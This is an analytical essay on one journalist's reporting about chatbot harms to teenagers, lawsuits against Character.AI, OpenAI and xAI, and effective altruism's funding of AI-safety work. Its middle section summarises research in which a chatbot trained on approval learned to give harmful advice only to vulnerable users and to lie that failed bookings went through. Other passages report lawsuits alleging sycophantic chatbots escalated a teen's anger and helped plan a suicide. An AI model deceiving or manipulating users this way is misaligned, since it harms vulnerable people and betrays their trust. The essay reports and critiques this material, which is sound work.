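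Chiriguayo and Ta's *Some teens' relationships with chatbots can spiral toward danger* summarizes a radio interview from that week, in which Tiku explained that developers design the characters to be agreeable and to reflect what people say to them. The mothers' lawyers called the messages "sycophantic", a term for chatbots telling users what pleases them. In J.F.'s case, they argued, the chatbot matched his anger at his parents and then escalated it. They said Character.AI had put "prolonged engagement" ahead of safety. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the families, the claims include a defective product, negligence and violations of children's privacy law. Character.AI wouldn't comment on the case but said it was building a model for teenagers. Google, which had licensed the app's technology and rehired its founders, said it had never had a role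 in designing or managing Character.AI's models.

If the screenshots are genuine, they prove that the app sent those messages to a minor, which is damaging in itself. They are weaker evidence of what made J.F. ill. His mother found that the dates of the chats matched changes in his behavior, including a falling-out with his younger brother after a bot told him his parents loved his siblings more. That match is real evidence, and she knew him better than any expert did. But she compared the dates afterward, when she was desperate for an explanation, and a boy getting worse for some other reason might also have talked to the bots more often and more angrily. The full logs would show who raised each subject first and how often the bots calmed him down, but not what J.F. would have been like without the app.

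No jury will decide the point, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the cases of parents in Colorado, Florida, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The Florida case was an earlier suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide. It survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025, but that ruling meant only that her allegations could support a claim if they were true.

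### What happens when a chatbot learns from its users' approval

In *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (The Washington Post, 31 May 2025), Tiku reported on an experiment, which can test cause in a way that a family's history can't. The article opens with a therapy chatbot telling Pedro, a fictional recovering addict, that he needs "a small hit of meth" to get through the week.

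Pedro comes from a 2024 paper by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. They used it in four kinds of conversation: therapy, booking travel, advice on whether to try something harmful, and politics. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot to make the approved replies more likely and the others less likely, then collected new conversations and repeated the process until approval stopped rising. They generated about 128,000 opening situations in total.

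The researchers first assumed that every user would reward bad behavior. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence when users wanted it to. The booking chatbot learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through, because users couldn't see the error message.

Then they made the therapy users more realistic, so that most approved of sensible advice and only a small minority approved of harmful advice. Even when that minority was 2%, the chatbot learned to identify those users from their background information and gave harmful advice only to them. Suppose that out of 100 users, 98 approve only of good advice and 2 approve only of bad advice. A chatbot that always gives good advice gets 98 approvals, one that always gives bad advice gets 2, and one that can tell the groups apart and give each the advice it likes gets all 100. Training for approval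 therefore rewards the chatbot for finding the vulnerable users, however few, as long as something in the conversation identifies them.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. When Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, the therapy chatbot stayed harmful even though its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity improved. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk people out of making them instead.

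No real people took part in the experiment. The researchers told the simulated users what to reward, so the results don't show how many real users would reward harmful advice or how often commercial chatbots give it. The researchers argue that even a very small number of such users would be enough for a chatbot to learn to give harmful advice, which seems right for a company that has hundreds of millions of users and trains directly on their feedback. Tiku made clear in her article that Pedro was fictional, but she didn't explain that language models had supplied all the feedback.

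She had a real case to compare with the experiment. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that, by the company's own account, had been "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions". The update had used versions of the experiment's methods, including training on users' thumbs up. Carroll told her he hadn't expected major labs to adopt such methods so soon. He also said that if a chatbot behaves badly with only a few people, nobody outside the company is likely to notice, because chats are more private than social media posts.

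Tiku described other ways of keeping people talking to chatbots. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted chatbots that drew on people's earlier chats and their activity on Instagram and Facebook, so that the AI would "know you better and better". Google boasted that voice conversations with Gemini lasted five times as long as typed ones. A study of nearly 1,000 people by OpenAI and MIT found that those who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the correlation doesn't show whether heavier use had these effects or lonely people turned to ChatGPT more.

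### Adam Raine's months with ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide the following April, at 16. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, claiming that GPT-4o's humanlike manner and sycophancy led to his death (Fortune, 2025). They also alleged that it had helped him plan his suicide and advised him to hide an earlier attempt from them. GPT-4o was the model whose safety tests took one week, but those tests covered catastrophic risks, and more time for them might not have made any difference to Adam.

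According to figures from the complaint reproduced by Tech Policy Press, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's automatic monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The difference in mentions is less damning than it sounds, because chatbots write much longer messages than teenagers do, and a message urging someone to call a suicide hotline counts as a mention of suicide. The flags are better evidence, but of a different problem, which is that the conversations continued even though OpenAI's own software had detected that this user was in trouble.

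In December 2025 the Post published an analysis of Adam's ChatGPT use, based on data from his parents' lawyers (Mukesh, 2025, *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*). His time on the chatbot grew from an hour a day in January to five hours in March, according to *Chatbots under lens*, a summary of the article. The Post counted 74 suicide warnings from the chatbot.

OpenAI had answered the suit in November, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. The difference between 74 and "more than 100" may only mean the two sides counted different things. OpenAI (2025) also complained that the parents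 had quoted selectively from the chats, and gave the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

Both sides are drawing on the same record, and each has found passages that support its case. Adam's long history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. It doesn't clear the company, because a product can make an existing illness worse, and the test under California law is generally whether something was a substantial factor in a death, not whether it was the only one. The warnings show that the safeguards were working in some sense, but also that the chatbot kept talking to a boy after dozens of signs that he might kill himself. The five hours a day could be a cause of his decline, a result of it, or both.

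None of the wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT had reached trial when the Post published its analysis. The number of cases against OpenAI has kept growing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight new ones from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

### The lawsuits over Grok

Tiku's work on Grok concerns victims who may never have used it. *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM* (Chen, 2026) reported that a Wyoming woman had become the fourth plaintiff in a federal suit against xAI over child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in August 2026. She alleges that her stepfather used Grok to turn a childhood photograph of her into thousands of abusive images. Three Tennessee teenagers had started the suit in March with similar allegations about their own photographs.

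Cause is easier to establish here in one respect, because nobody has to work out how a chatbot affected someone's state of mind. Account records or the files themselves could settle whether Grok made the images. It is harder to decide how much responsibility xAI bears for what a user asked for. The woman's lawyers say her stepfather chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other AI models, but according to Datta (2026), in *Wyoming Woman Joins Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's xAI*, they plead this "on information and belief", meaning they believe it without having direct proof. Musk had written in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok, and that it produces images only when users request them and refuses illegal requests.

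On 23 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that two Democratic attorneys general were suing several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualized images. The attorneys general allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Because that accusation concerns the company's intent, the internal warnings that Tiku, Siddiqui and Dwoskin reported in their xAI story could matter more in court than any testimony from the victims.

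## What did she report about effective altruism, and how did its members respond?

### From mosquito nets to rogue AI

Tiku's two long stories about effective altruism (EA), published in November 2022 and July 2023, describe a movement that first focused on global poverty and came to spend heavily on addressing the dangers of AI.

The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011. It covered groups such as GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. The movement's early supporters paid for a lot of mosquito nets because they prevent malaria cheaply. Some supporters took well-paid jobs so they could give more away, which they called "earning to give".

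The same kind of arithmetic can favor very different causes. A project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves, on average, 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive. Including another 100 trillion people who might live in the future raises that figure to about 100 million. Longtermists, who give great weight to those future people, can therefore rank a tiny reduction in the risk above any number of nets. The one-in-a-million estimate is the weak point, because researchers can compare villages with and without nets but can't run that kind of trial on extinction.

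Tiku (2022) reported in *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny* that effective altruism's Oxford founders had ties from the beginning to a Bay Area subculture whose leading thinkers included the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom both feared that AI as smart as humans could quickly get out of control. Their concern might have stayed confined to online forums if rich donors hadn't taken it up. Around 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety research.

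Tiku covers effective altruism's funding better than its philosophy. She wrote that for Bostrom an existential risk is anything that stands in the way of a far-off utopia of "digital people". But his definition includes human extinction, which would kill everyone alive, so someone who doesn't care about digital people can still object to it.

Her spending figures came from Open Philanthropy, the main funding vehicle of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, since renamed Coefficient Giving. It had given $728.8 million to global health and development, nearly three times the $255.8 million it had given to reducing risks from advanced AI. Another $234 million had gone to the growth of the EA community. Tiku contrasted the AI money with $4.9 million for air quality in South Asia, a cause that Open Philanthropy had only recently begun to fund. She gave running totals rather than yearly figures,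 so readers can't tell from them whether priorities were changing.

### Sam Bankman-Fried's reputation

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of EA's founders, met Sam Bankman-Fried when the future head of FTX was a junior at MIT interested in protesting factory farming. MacAskill encouraged him to go into finance instead. When Bankman-Fried started a trading firm, Alameda Research, his first employees and the connection that brought in his first $50 million came from EA. For a time, half of Alameda's profits allegedly went to charities linked to EA, though that claim comes from a profile commissioned by Sequoia Capital, which had invested in FTX.

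In February 2022 Bankman-Fried announced the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser. The fund's largest grants went to the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, and Tiku pointed out that MacAskill and the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, were advisers to both. She found similar overlap throughout the movement, where nonprofit directors moved to grantmaking organizations and grant advisers sat on the boards of grant recipients.

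Carla Zoe Cremer, a doctoral student who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said members prized being "value-aligned", a vague term that had come to mark who belonged. This helped them trust one another, she said, but also led them to put alignment above expertise and tolerate some conflicts of interest. Cremer is one critic, though a well-placed one, and some members also had doubts. In December 2021, someone had asked on the movement's forum whether EA was suffering from "Too Much Money".

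The headline makes a stronger claim than the article, that the movement "shielded" Bankman-Fried from scrutiny. Tiku wrote that his closeness to EA "often helped deflect" the attention that a man who got rich quickly in an unregulated offshore industry might otherwise have attracted. She had some evidence for this. Profiles kept mentioning his Toyota Corolla and his plan to give away his billions. On a podcast from 80,000 Hours, an EA careers charity, the host laughed off the idea that the pledge might be insincere. After FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried told Vox that he had to seem ethical because that is partly what reputations are made of.

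All of this supports the view that EA made him look good, but it doesn't identify a regulator, investor or reporter who asked fewer questions as a result. Plenty of other things could have had the same effect, including the crypto boom, the professional investors who had backed him and the nearly $36 million he spent on the 2022 midterm elections.

Better evidence came out four months later, in March 2023, when Charlotte Alter reported in *Time* that people who had worked with Bankman-Fried at Alameda had warned EA leaders, including MacAskill, about him in 2018 and 2019. They had described dishonesty, careless management and relationships with subordinates, and several senior employees had quit. None of those who gave the warnings foresaw a fraud on the scale for which a jury convicted him in November 2023. When FTX failed, MacAskill wrote that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money,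 he had betrayed the community's trust. That may be true, but some of the community's leaders had had reasons to trust him less for years.

The warnings make "shielded" easier to defend, because leaders who had heard them kept working with Bankman-Fried and letting him benefit from their reputation, and outsiders could not have known what those leaders had heard. Neither Tiku nor Alter showed that anyone in EA knowingly hid a crime, if that is what the word means.

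### Gabriel Mukobi's club at Stanford

The second story, *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*, ran on 5 July 2023, and the Anchorage Daily News reprinted it. It centers on Gabriel Mukobi, a 23-year-old who had just graduated from Stanford.

During a gap year in the pandemic, Mukobi first heard the theory that AI could wipe out humanity. He cared mostly about animal welfare then, and he found the theory hard to believe. Later he joined Stanford's EA club. By 2022 AI was improving so fast that the warnings seemed prescient to him, and that summer he announced a new group, Stanford AI Alignment, in a blog post that included a drawing of a tree. The soil was a broad group of students, the roots were the most promising of them, and the trunk was the pipeline that would carry them upward.

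In September, Mukobi emailed Stanford's student lists about a seminar that counted for course credit. He wrote that AI could bring a world without disease or poverty, or human extinction, and offered free boba tea. The email did not mention effective altruism. He wrote to the lists again after the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. About 100 students had completed the group's courses by the time the story ran. Stanford has roughly 17,000 students, and Mukobi thought it lagged behind Berkeley, so "fixated" is a poor description of the university.

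He wrote in his launch post that, to protect its reputation, the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors." Those professors were best able to tell students what was wrong with the arguments. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who taught a freshman class on human extinction, had a related worry about the movement's online forums, where writers revised their posts in response to comments. He saw this as a kind of peer review and liked the readable prose, but thought the process cut out academia and its experts.

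Edwards was also the story's main skeptic about the danger itself. When asked whether AI could take over the computers it would need to end humanity, he said, "Not happening." He reasoned that too many humans were involved and would be for 20 or 30 years. Timnit Gebru said that worries about extinction had "hijacked" the conversation, and other AI ethicists said these worries distracted from racist mortgage algorithms and the unpaid use of artists' work. The investor Marc Andreessen objected instead that such fears would slow the technology down.

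Even so, after ChatGPT came out, Edwards had come to think there should be room to study AI safety, though he still considered climate change a bigger threat. His teaching partner, the epidemiologist Steve Luby, seemed to find the arguments persuasive and said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned.

Open Philanthropy had given Edwards and Luby more than $1.5 million to start a research initiative on existential risk. Its new fellowship paid student organizers up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses. Tiku wrote that the foundation had put "nearly half a billion dollars" into a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI.

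### What the Forum made of it

On the day the story appeared, Lizka (2023) summarized it for the Effective Altruism Forum in *Washington Post article about EA university groups* and reminded readers to be civil. The highest-scoring reply came from Aaron Gertler, who worked for Open Philanthropy. He thanked Tiku for letting the foundation respond to several points before publication and did not call any of her figures false.

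Gertler did think the figures needed context. He wrote that the half billion was roughly right for eight years of spending on AI if it included work on EA and existential risk that was only partly about AI. (The AI and community-growth totals in Tiku's earlier story add up to $489.8 million, so she may have combined the same two categories.) Less than 5% of it had gone to student groups and courses, he wrote, which would be under $25 million. An organizer could earn $80,000 only by working full-time for a year in an expensive city. He gave one American group's budget as typical, with about $2,800 for food at events, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat.

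That comes to $7,500, far less than $100,000. Tiku's numbers were accurate, but they were mostly upper limits, and she introduced the half billion right after writing that philanthropists were recruiting "an army of elite college students". Many readers must have concluded that students received far more of the money than they did.

Nathan Young thought the piece was "within tolerance" and fairly supportive in tone. Jeff Kaufman disagreed about the tone, which he put at about 40% of the way from unsupportive to supportive, though he thought Tiku had tried to get the facts right. He objected to loaded words such as "enthralled", and to a contrast between the serious dangers that worried Edwards and the "purely hypothetical" one that worried students. Kaufman wrote that autonomous weapons were hypothetical too, as was anything else that might wipe out humanity. He was wrong about the weapons,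 since Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and attack radars by itself for decades, but he was right about extinction, since nuclear winter, which Edwards taught about, has never happened either.

Kaufman also complained about Tiku's treatment of Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive. In describing his 2016 blog post on why the foundation would prioritize AI, Tiku mentioned that his wife and brother-in-law had co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic didn't exist until 2021, so the family connection can't explain the post. The connection is still relevant to how the foundation made decisions after 2021, and a reporter who left it out would have deserved criticism.

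Lizka suggested that journalists don't usually write their own headlines. Another commenter, Linch, thought this was beside the point, because people who complain about a bad headline don't care which employee wrote it. James Herbert asked ChatGPT to assess the article's attitude, and it found skepticism about EA and a more mixed view of AI safety. ChatGPT also put quotation marks around "legitimate field" and "extremely improbable scenario", phrases that don't occur in the reprinted article.

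### What the money can and can't explain

An idea can spread because of its donors and still be true. Even if Mukobi's students had come only for the tea and free books, AI could still be dangerous, just as malaria is deadly regardless of whether billionaires paid for the mosquito nets. To show that the fear of extinction is mistaken, a critic has to find a fault in the argument for it, as Edwards tried to do when he said too many humans were involved.

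The funding matters to anyone who judges the danger by how many bright people believe in it. Funders paid for much of that agreement, or at least for the clubs, fellowships and co-working spaces where it formed, so it is weaker evidence than if the same people had reached their views separately. But funding didn't determine everyone's views. Edwards accepted a share of $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and kept telling reporters that an AI takeover wasn't going to happen. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, were famous long before any campus club could have recruited them.

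Gebru's complaint would be valid even if the danger were real, because donors choose which problems get researchers. A student who can earn a living by organizing around rogue AI, but not by studying mortgage algorithms, has a reason to choose the first. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Tiku that the foundation had picked AI risk partly because others were neglecting it. He and Gertler also argued that the two kinds of harm have the same cause, which is AI systems not behaving as their designers intend. That argument applies to some cases of bias, but not to an image generator built on artists' unpaid work, since it may be doing exactly what its designers wanted.

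Gertler compared the dispute to climate policy, where nobody treats concern about rising seas as a distraction from today's storms. The comparison shows that the two concerns are compatible, but a student still has only one career to devote to them. Neither Tiku's article nor the Forum thread has the figures to show whether AI ethics lost money or attention to AI safety.

There is better evidence that money can buy an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a reprint of an April Post story, reported that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British AI safety group, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million. Yet research by another AI safety group, the Seismic Foundation, found that the public still ranked existential risk last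 among its worries about AI.

### September 2026

In 2023 Tiku called human extinction caused by AI a "theoretical but cataclysmic outcome". The Post still used the phrase "more theoretical" in its April 2026 story on influencers, and reported, without citing a survey, that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a long social media post. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward AI that improves itself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI. Fortune (2026), which made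 the comparison, considered the reach new, though probably not the argument. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon never told the public what to do.

Hinton backed the warning, as did Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, who said that most people could die. Christiano had already put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023, although Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) presented him as someone who had long expected gradual progress and a safe outcome. His view seems to have changed most on how soon the danger will come, since he now speaks of the "very near term".

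In her 2023 story, Tiku treated extinction mainly as a belief, and asked who held it and who paid to spread it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) treated it as a safety problem, comparing the warnings to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-10 chance of catastrophe. The comparison is incomplete because engineers can estimate the risk of a crash from earlier flights, whereas nobody has a record of earlier superintelligences. Calling the risk "theoretical" is accurate in that sense, but it will remain accurate until it is too late to act, so the label is a bad guide to how worried people should be.

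The critics' case has changed less. In August 2023 the Taipei Times (2023) carried warnings that an obsession with extinction distracted from data theft and biased algorithms. Three years later, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) made much the same argument about data centers and AI weapons. In *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the scenarios "sci-fi" and said they helped the labs recruit. *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) argued that the story positioned Anthropic and OpenAI to make the most money.

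By 2026 some people who fear extinction were also objecting to EA's links with the AI industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in the Post's April story that many in AI safety risked being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. Connor Williams made that case against the whole movement in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026). Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic, so the family connection that Kaufman thought Tiku had overemphasized was one of several ties between the movement's largest funder and a leading AI company.
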